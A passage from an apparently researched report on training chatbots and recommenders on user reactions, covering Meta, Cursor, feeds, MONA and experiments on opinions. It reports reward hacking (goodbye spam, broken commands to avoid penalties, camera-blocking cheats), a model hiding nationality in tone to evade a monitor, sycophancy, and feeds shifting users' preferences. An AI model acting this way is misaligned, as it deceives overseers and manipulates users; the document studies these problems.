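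Supporters of measurement can fairly count this as a success. A one-week test revealed a failure that the user-traffic score did not show, and the next version raised depth by 19.4 percent. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar problem. One RL-trained recommender changed the time users spent by only 0.01 percent, and the paper warns that higher reward-model scores may not increase engagement.

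Frequent updates also have a clear justification. Meta's preference models predicted the preferred reply in the next batch of annotators' live chats only 50 to 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Training on the new batch raised this to between 63 and 67 percent.

The evidence for the ceiling is weaker. Meta writes that later versions stayed within it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 percent on user traffic and the largest breadth gain. Version 11 also did well at 66.5 percent. The gap between each version's two win rates looks more informative. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, but a single failure is not enough to set a threshold.

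### Training on predicted "love" reactions

Han and colleagues, another team at Meta, did put a user signal into the reward. They trained a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. They chose this signal partly because hearts were linked to retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

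The predictor worked well as a check before release. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots with the same weights for helpfulness and safety, 0.7 and 0.3, but different weights for predicted hearts. At each step, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the best-scoring one. They call this RL, although it is close to rejection sampling, the method in which *CharacterFlywheel* used its two user signals.

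| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7 percent gain only just reaches statistical significance, and it is less certain than that result suggests because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although some users probably sent several.

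The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbots also learned to say goodbye, because users often give a heart as they leave, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. Both chatbots trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn.

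An A/B test on hearts alone would have ranked that chatbot first. Han and colleagues found the habit by reading replies, a method they describe as too coarse and impossible to scale. Careful reading is still a kind of measurement, but it worked here only because anyone could recognise the fault in the text.

The experiment also bears on the claim that annotators miss what users value. The helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained on annotators' judgements, fell by 16 percent as hearts rose by 28 percent, so annotators and users reward different things. This could mean annotators undervalue warmth, or that users reward warmth even when the answer is worse. The heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the second explanation is at least plausible for questions of fact.

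### Coding tools

The argument for training on users' reactions is stronger where users have to use the result. Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's coding model on programmers' responses, argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users. In simulated training, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer trying to finish a job will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

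Cursor at first discarded cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. In an A/B test of the training, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

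Training on users' reactions can make a product less intrusive. Cursor reports that a new version of its autocomplete tool made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them.

Users' corrections contain more information than their clicks. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an autocomplete model to produce the code that programmers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, left in a file after fixing or replacing a suggestion. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. This method is imitation rather than RL, so most of the proposed restrictions would not apply to it.

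Code also offers a check that doesn't depend on the user's feelings, because it either runs or fails. A conversation with an AI companion has no such check. Acceptance rates are still an imperfect measure, since they would also rise if programmers came to rely on the tool and reviewed its suggestions less carefully.

### Large feeds

Most large feeds still choose items mainly by predicting how users will react. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a model predicts the chance that a user will like, share or keep watching each item, a formula combines the predictions into a score, and the feed shows the items with the highest scores. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL is scarce in the largest recommenders, partly because it has to explore hundreds of millions of items.

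Companies that use RL often give it a limited job. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube's best-known RL recommender only nominated videos, and a separate model built the page from these and other nominations. YouTube judged the recommender on watch time.

Meta's newer method arranges a list of about ten videos for Instagram Reels or Facebook. It looks for the list with the highest total value:

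list value = sum over positions of (chance the user is still watching) × (predicted value of the item, given the items before it)

The program builds the list one video at a time, keeping several partial lists and estimating how much more reward each could gain. It raised time spent by 1.14 percent on Reels and 0.72 percent on Facebook. It plans ahead only to the end of a short list.

Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest train a policy to plan recommendations over a session. They train it on a simulator that uses the existing recommender's predictions in place of a real user, so exploration does not expose people to bad recommendations. In an A/B test on a video platform, the policy raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 percent.

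Kuaishou has gone furthest towards replacing the whole recommender. In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a single RL-trained model matched the company's complex existing system. When a reward model also selected among its outputs, time in the app rose by 0.54 percent. The second version of OneRec added another 0.467 percent. Kuaishou's engineers want to optimise long-term value directly.

Small percentage gains like these are worth a great deal on a large platform. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new way to choose among candidate lists on Kuaishou's main feed, which more than 400 million people use for over two hours a day. The method raised time in the app by 0.351 percent, or about 25 seconds a day per person. Across all those users, that would be about 2.8 million hours a day.

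The gains can also be large where the reward is close to revenue. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that an RL system for live-streams increased revenue by 38.64 percent. The same method raised weekly retention on the short-video feed by 0.021 percent. For 400 million users, that is 84,000 people, although the paper equates it with millions of additional active users.

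Users' interests also count against the rule that would allow training only on immediate clicks. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues found that people who clicked more than usual for the number of images they saw were less likely to become regular users. Their system rewards behaviour that predicts return visits and penalises images that users open and abandon within a second. A feed trained on clicks alone would count some of those abandoned visits as successes. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a similar approach at YouTube, where a deployed system combines short-term predictions to optimise what they call long-term user satisfaction.

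But the longer-term goal is often to form a habit. Wang and colleagues look for behaviour that precedes a change from at most one active day a week to at least three. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify recommender that aims for recurring listening habits, which many listeners would be glad to acquire. Return visits are better evidence of satisfaction than clicks because people can leave a service they dislike, but people who can't stop also come back, as with the late-night poker videos.

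### What the tests measure

Meta tracked many features of its characters' replies, including needless refusals, length, emoji and preachy tone, but it measured users only by their engagement over seven days. *CharacterFlywheel* lists well-being among the product's purposes and cites research on chatbots and loneliness, but it reports no measure of users' mood, loneliness or reliance on the characters.

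Tests of feeds are similar. Kuaishou tested OneRec and SWIM for a week each and measured time in the app and retention. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) describes a 14-day test of notifications on Douyin, a Chinese short-video app. That test at least counted "negative experience" alongside active days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with around 12 million users in each group, but the outcomes were still visits, saves and time spent. Longer tests of engagement would show whether a gain lasts, but not whether it is good for the user.

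OneRec's second version shows how much the choice of measures matters. In the main test, where the new model handled about a quarter of the test group's requests, all the engagement measures rose. The engineers then let it handle every request from a separate 1 percent of users. Comments rose by 29 percent, but views of new videos fell by 44.7 percent and recommendations became more clustered. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls these trends concerning. The company could see them because it was already tracking the health of its video supply, on which its business depends.

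Version 12 failed visibly because people chatted less, but a version can harm users without reducing engagement. One that made lonely people more dependent on a character could raise both breadth and depth, and the same process would keep it and build on it. Repeating the cycle more often would then make the harm worse.

Supporters of measurement could answer by measuring more. Meta already assigns users to groups at random to test each new version, so it could ask both groups about loneliness, reliance or regret at little extra cost. The answers would protect users only if Meta were willing to reject a version that raised engagement but left people worse off.

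## The case for correcting the objective instead

A company could keep training its systems over long horizons but change the reward so that a system gains nothing by changing its users. People who favour this agree that training on clicks rewards a feed for making users easier to please, but they doubt that a restriction is the best answer, because planning ahead has good uses and even a myopic feed can change people. Their proposals all need information that a click log does not contain, such as what a user would have wanted without the feed.

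### Penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that designers forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences, then train it to avoid changes the designers do not trust. The forecast comes from a neural network trained on old logs, which takes what a user saw and picked and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. An assumed rule for how people choose converts that distribution into a prediction of the next pick, and training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.

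To test a new recommender, the program lets it choose a set of items, simulates the user's pick, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs shows how preferences would probably change. Earlier recommenders have already influenced the people in the logs, so another network uses a user's later picks to infer the preferences they probably had on arrival. The program can then simulate how that user's history would have gone with a different recommender.

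Designers must also decide which changes in users' preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust and treat large departures from these as suspect, without trying to define good changes. The simplest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would happen if the feed chose items at random, which they call the natural preference shift. The random feed approximates an ideal that nobody can observe, in which people have access to all content and control how their own tastes develop.

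The penalty depends on how much more the user values their picks with the preferences they have acquired than they would have with the safe ones. Subtracting it from engagement and rearranging gives an objective with three parts:

score = value under current preferences + w₁ × value under initial preferences + w₂ × value under natural preferences

A feed that makes people like whatever it shows raises only the first part. It scores lower on the other two if those people would otherwise have disliked the items.

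### The simulation and its costs

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. They also chose less randomly when their preferences were in some regions of the circle, so a feed could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which RL would act on this incentive.

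The table gives the average total value of users' picks over a series of recommendations, judged by each set of preferences. These results assume that designers know exactly how users change.

| Training | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
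| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL produced the most engagement, but its users ended up picking things that would have been worth nothing to them when they arrived. The penalty reversed this. However, the penalised feed was trained to maximise the equally weighted sum in the last column, so its high score shows that the training worked, not that users were better off.

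The penalty reduced engagement under RL by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but Kuaishou's engineers reported a half-percent gain in time spent as a success. Penalised RL also produced less engagement than myopic training with no penalty. A company that cared mainly about engagement would do better to train myopically without the penalty, although its users' preferences would shift more than under penalised RL.

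In practice, designers would have to rely on the learned model of users. When feeds were trained and evaluated with that model, the ranking stayed the same, with the penalised feed ahead. But the model overestimated the unpenalised feed's sum, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. That error of 3.8 points fell to 2.6 for an unpenalised feed trained on the true simulated users. This is what one would expect if training exploits the model's mistakes, and a penalty computed from the same model would miss some of the shifts it was meant to prevent.

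The assumed rule for how people choose is another weak point. In the simulation, estimates held up fairly well when the rule was somewhat wrong. With real people, designers could check only whether the predicted picks were right, and different preferences can lead to the same picks.

### Setting the weight

The calm and provocative items from the earlier example show how much depends on the weights. Over ten steps, the provocative item gets 7 clicks and the calm item 5. If the user had kept their starting preferences, the provocative item would have got only 4, while the calm item would still have got 5. Suppose the objective adds *w* times the clicks expected under the starting preferences:

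provocative: 7 + 4*w*

calm: 5 + 5*w*

The calm item scores higher only when *w* is greater than 2. With a weight of 1, as in the simulation, the feed would still change the user. Over 100 steps, the weight would have to exceed 2.9, because a changed user gives extra clicks for longer. Designers therefore cannot choose a safe weight without knowing roughly how much they could gain by changing people.

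Adding natural preferences makes things worse in this example, because the baseline would favour the provocative item, which the penalty was supposed to discourage. A random feed would show that item half the time, and that alone would make the user more likely to click on it. Under the resulting preferences, the provocative item is worth about 6.1 clicks over ten steps and the calm item 5.

The penalty can also block welcome changes. A listener who discovers a new genre has moved away from their initial preferences, and a feed that helped them discover it would lose reward. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and that their method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders.

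### Cutting the path through the user

A penalty reduces the reward a feed gets for changing users, but changing them may still earn more reward than leaving them alone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive completely. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Users' preferences are a central example, since few people would want engineers to write down which political views a feed should produce.

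A path-specific objective gives a recommendation no credit for the clicks it gets by changing the user:

score of action *a* = expected return after *a*, with the user's preferences developing as they would have after a default action

Designers can supply the default preferences by holding them at their current values, by applying a rule for how preferences usually drift, or by simulating a policy they trust. The frozen preference model in *Agent Incentives* holds them fixed.

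Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary RL agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

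That last detail partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's complaint that frozen preference models keep serving a user's old tastes after those tastes have changed. A path-specific feed can respond to a new interest in politics without having been rewarded for creating it, if it can observe that interest.

With the calm and provocative items, the method needs no weight. It compares 0.5 with 0.4 at every step and chooses the calm item. But as with myopic training, showing the provocative item twice during exploration would be enough to make it the better choice. The feed would then keep showing it and change the user further, even with no incentive to change them.

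Farquhar and colleagues call the missing condition *stability*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing the delicate state are unlikely to damage it. They tested their method in a simulated feed where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it, and recommendations remained about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate feed shows people the same topics repeatedly, which was enough to narrow their tastes in this simulation.

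The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already cope with influence from many sources. It also describes how this could fail, if the content that most interests someone today would also radicalise them. The method removes the system's incentive to influence users, so it protects them only where that incentive was the main problem.

Correcting the objective also requires a lot of knowledge. Designers need a causal diagram, some way to observe preferences and a default policy they trust. Beyond a single step, even a perfectly run experiment cannot measure the effect the method is supposed to maximise, because no real user can receive one recommendation while their preferences develop as if they had received another. Designers have to calculate the effect in a simulator or make further assumptions. A/B tests, which companies use to check almost everything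 else, could show whether preferences drifted less but not whether the objective was computed correctly.

### One-step training with an overseer's approval

Another way to separate planning from user tampering is to let the training look only one step ahead and have someone else do the planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

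immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgements or a hand-written rule. The system can learn to make sacrifices now for a later benefit, but only if the overseer can see why they make sense. A long series of small steps that wins reward in a way nobody understands gets no extra credit.

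In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary RL taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The model did not learn to do this when it was given one-step training with the same rewards.

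The method depends on how the overseer forms the forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of having a frozen copy of the model complete the task, the hidden signals came back. The overseer has to approve actions based on whether they look sensible in advance, without using what happened afterwards.

This would exclude some rewards that look myopic. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest, for example, reward behaviour within a session that predicts return visits. A feed trained on these rewards one step at a time would formally have a short horizon, but the rewards would already reflect what brings people back, including anything that works by forming a habit. Approval would have to come from an overseer who had asked whether the habit was good for the user.

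MONA also doesn't prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since a flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. The system can still earn reward by manipulating whoever gives the approval, so using the user as the overseer would bring back much of the original problem. A company could pay trained reviewers or use another model, but it would then lose some of the information about ordinary users' priorities that made their reactions attractive.

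Training this way could greatly reduce performance, because the system will not discover good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a small grid game in which a program can cheat by blocking a camera and collecting a reward twice. In the original experiments, ordinary RL cheated in 91.5 percent of cases, whereas MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned model. The best version never cheated either, but it did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the poor result may reflect too little training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because a program that has barely learned the game may not have learned to cheat.

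None of these experiments includes a person whose preferences change. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for future systems whose plans people cannot follow, and for the systems of early 2025 they recommended better monitoring instead. An overseer judging a feed would face a different difficulty, because each recommendation may look harmless and the harm may come from seeing hundreds of them.

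### Surveys and regret

A company could replace clicks with a measure closer to what is good for users, instead of removing part of the reward. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes work by Anwar and Hardt that separates what tempts people from what serves their long-term interests. A feed can exploit that difference by steering people to things that engage but do not satisfy them. The paper's own measure is regret, the loss a person feels when their choice turns out worse than something they passed up. In work on bandit algorithms, regret instead means the reward the platform lost by recommending badly.

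Surveys could supply this kind of reward. A company would wait a while after users saw an item, ask a sample of them whether they were glad to have seen it, train a model to predict the answers, and reward the feed for showing items with high predictions. The delay is meant to capture considered judgement instead of impulse, since a person may rate a video differently after a night's sleep.

But few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports on POPROX, a research platform that sends news recommendations to continuing users. The POPROX team thinks surveys can show whether a recommender helps people develop their interests. But the team found almost no published research that follows users' experience over time or shows how long a change in the recommender takes to have an effect.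 To keep its surveys short, the team measures each quality with a single question, and it is considering whether it must pay people to respond.

Better survey questions would reduce the reward for simple tricks, but a survey answer is still a user's reaction. If training counts answers given weeks later, a feed can still raise those ratings by changing what satisfies the user.

### Well-being as a training goal

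In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot providers should offer at least one widely available mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would turn it on themselves. They could ask the chatbot to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or act as a coach who challenges them. When it disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and users could overrule it.

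They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation. A rater who sees one reply at a time would not mark it down.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several training signals. The easiest to obtain are features of a single reply that psychologists connect with well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty or separates sympathy from agreement. A harder option is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by their results, collected days or weeks later, and prefer those that left people with less regret or a clearer view of their situation.

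Later outcomes are a more direct guide to users' well-being than immediate reactions are, but a chatbot can improve its score on later outcomes by changing how the user feels next month, which it can't do with immediate reactions. A chatbot rewarded for low regret could help people make better decisions, or it could persuade them that their bad decisions were fine. The broadest restriction would also forbid training on later outcomes, because that is long-horizon training on user signals. It could therefore stop a company from training directly for users' welfare, even though it is meant to protect them.

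Critics object that such measurements are noisy and invade privacy, and that a company would impose its own idea of a good life. On privacy, Anderson and colleagues propose that people opt in and that providers collect as little data as possible. They also point out that engagement already shapes people's lives without anyone checking the results. They answer the charge of paternalism by citing the user's right to choose the mode and overrule its advice, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. They offer an argument and report no trained chatbot, so they leave open whether the signals would work. People who rely most heavily on an agreeable chatbot may also be the least likely to choose one that challenges them.

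Another objection is that companies could leave the training alone and add protective features to the product. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting those features. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* offers some evidence from a large randomised field experiment, in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' responses to the campaign, which made the platform more engaging, and the effects lasted after the campaign ended.

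### A recommender that discourages long sessions

A feed could also include a module that works against overuse. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two modules. One earns +1 when a user accepts a recommendation and −1 when they reject it. The other earns +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use goes on too long. In the paired version, feedback to either module updates both.

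The simulated users combine habit with planning. The value of an action is a weighted average of its value according to planning, with weight β, and its value according to habit, with weight 1 − β. Short use can turn into prolonged use, which has bad after-effects. When the feed only maximised engagement, most simulated users who found nearly all content addictive became addicted, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left.

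Adding the opposing module reduced addiction, but many users eventually stopped using the feed. Updating both modules together produced more users who alternated between the feed and healthy activities. Livella and colleagues say this did not sacrifice engagement, but their short paper gives no figures for the size of either effect. The simulation also defines in advance which use is harmful. A real feed would have data only on how long someone watched, so without some further measure of the user's interests, it would have to treat two hours of lectures the same as two hours of compulsive scrolling.

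### Which preferences should count

All of these corrections need a standard for judging what a system does to a person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that there may be no correct standard when the person's preferences change. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget this and order a burger. The assistant can respect her earlier wish or her present one. It might also have soothed her worries about her health until she was content with the burgers, and she would then report being satisfied.

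Ordinary RL adds up rewards R over time. Carroll and colleagues replace R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person can judge the same event good in one state of mind and bad in another, so the total has no definite value until someone decides which θ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
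|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| Constrained | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | May permit little beyond inaction |
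| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Misses delayed costs and still allows quick influence |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Most of the corrections above match rows in this table. The 2022 penalty mixes real-time, initial and natural-shift judgements. Path-specific objectives rely on natural shifts, and a survey taken afterwards is close to the final judgement. Under MONA, the overseer chooses which judgement to use.

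An example shows the problem with real-time judgement. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theory videos and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is positive from the third video onwards, so a system that plans at least three videos ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than by leaving them alone, changing them is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

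Relying on initial preferences avoids this only if Bob starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when training begins, the system will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him in it.

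The formal description of a case is not enough to determine which answer is right. If the system showed Bob opera instead of conspiracy videos, and he disliked it at first and then came to love it, the numbers could be exactly the same, yet many people would approve of the system's influence. A designer who wants to forbid one and allow the other has to make a judgement about conspiracy theories and opera, however much data they have on Bob's reactions.

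Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, which permits a system only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having none. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this rule, because the sceptic and the believer disagree about everything else.

These simple, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail on a real feed. Many practical cases may be easier, because someone who lost a night's sleep to videos may regret it by any standard they have ever held. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and they hope that AI systems could do the same. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim to have found the *correct* objective than against attempts to improve on clicks.

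It does not clearly favour a restriction either. Myopic training is one of the eight objectives, and a myopic feed can still show clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces users' trust later. Training over a longer horizon can correct that mistake by counting the clicks lost when users stop trusting the feed. Stopping the training would avoid the need to write an objective, but whatever replaced it would still influence people.

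### Preferences about preferences

One reply is to ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome. People have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes but wish not to want them, and someone who dislikes opera may hope to acquire the taste. These meta-preferences give a designer a reason to treat opera and conspiracy theories differently, based on Bob's preferences rather than the company's.

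In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework, a person's reward function, R_θ, scores events but not changes from one state of mind to another. They suggest having it score those changes directly, and agree that this could help to distinguish legitimate influence. A system would then lose reward for turning Bob into a believer if he did not want to become one, however much he enjoyed the videos afterwards.

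But meta-preferences can change too. Once converted, Bob may be glad he changed and want his friends to convert as well. The designer then has to decide whether Bob's view of the change as a sceptic counts for more than his view as a believer, which is the original problem again. A system that talks to someone every day could also influence what kind of person they say they want to be.

A designer could allow a system to aim at a change only if the user wants it beforehand and still endorses it afterwards. This rule would prevent the system from converting Bob or soothing Alice. It would allow a coach to help the smoker, and it would require the system to stop encouraging the poet once he hated his life. But it would also prevent a system from aiming at changes people appreciate only afterwards, such as a taste for music they would never have agreed to try.

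## Whether users change outside simulations

The arguments for restricting the training and for correcting its objective both depend on systems changing their users. In the simulations, users changed because researchers had programmed them to. Experiments on real people have also found changes, but most were small, and several careful studies found none.

### What the experiments vary

An experiment can show that people change without showing that training on their reactions caused the change. Many researchers vary only exposure, by showing people more or less of some kind of content or by instructing a chatbot to argue a case. This tests whether a system's output can change the user's state. Others compare a company's real ranking algorithm with a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts the user follows. This tests the optimised product as a whole, but the two feeds differ in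 many ways besides optimisation.

To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two versions of a system that differed only in reward or horizon, then measure changes in the people as well as their clicks. None of the experiments below did this. The feeds in them probably weren't long-horizon planners either. Training at Twitter, now X, was closer to myopic. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) explains that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a post for two minutes.

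Most of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.1 SD would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Feeds and political opinions

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Yet their political knowledge, views on issues and hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation) did not change significantly.

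The same project tested other changes to Facebook's feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes one experiment that removed reshared posts and another that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation, even though what people saw changed a great deal, which is strong evidence for sceptics.

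The experiments had weaknesses, however. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking while the chronological experiment was running, so the ranked feed was not the usual one. People with a chronological feed also saw posts from friends who still had ranked feeds. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that stable attitudes generally do not respond to short-term product changes. It also argues that a chronological feed is not a reasonable baseline for strong claims about Facebook's algorithm unless we know which posts were available to show. A feed of only friends' original posts, for example, would probably perform very differently.

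Another problem is that these experiments only removed features people were already used to, so they could not detect any influence that persists after a feed is switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, therefore tested switching the ranked feed on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand. The table shows the effects in standard deviations (SD), with an asterisk for those that were not statistically significant.

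| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00* | 0.00* |
| Low well-being | +0.03* | +0.01* |

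Among people who had been using the chronological feed, about 25 percent of those who were switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off left people's opinions roughly unchanged, as in the 2020 experiments. The null results from 2020 are therefore compatible with the algorithm having influenced users before those experiments began.

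Users of the chronological feed may have been unusual, because it was not the default and they had chosen it. This could also explain the difference between the two directions. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups' demographics did not remove the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that personality or some other unmeasured trait could contribute.

This is the best evidence that a deployed feed changes opinions, but it does not isolate the effect of optimising for engagement. In the ranked feed, the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher, the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher, and the share of posts from news organisations was 15.5 points lower. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. An algorithm that promoted both sides might have a different effect or none.

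The results also offer little support for Russell's suggestion that feeds make people more extreme. Opinions became more conservative, mainly among Republicans and independents, but people did not become more partisan or more hostile to the other party. Views on the Trump investigations changed mostly among Trump's more loyal supporters, which is at most weak evidence that people became more extreme.

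Video recommendations have had even less effect on opinions, at least within half an hour. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more. In one version, three of the four took the same side as the last video. In the other, the four were evenly split.

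The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Opinions mostly did not change, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or did not, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions.

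Liu and colleagues varied what users were shown rather than how the recommender was optimised. They made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, partly because they had found no escalation on YouTube itself, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. Their results count against the popular idea that a feed quickly radicalises people in large numbers, but cannot rule out a slow effect, an effect on a small vulnerable group, or one from the recommender YouTube used before its 2019 changes.

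### Anger and hostility

Feeds have a clearer effect on how people feel while they read. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about every post without knowing which feed it came from.

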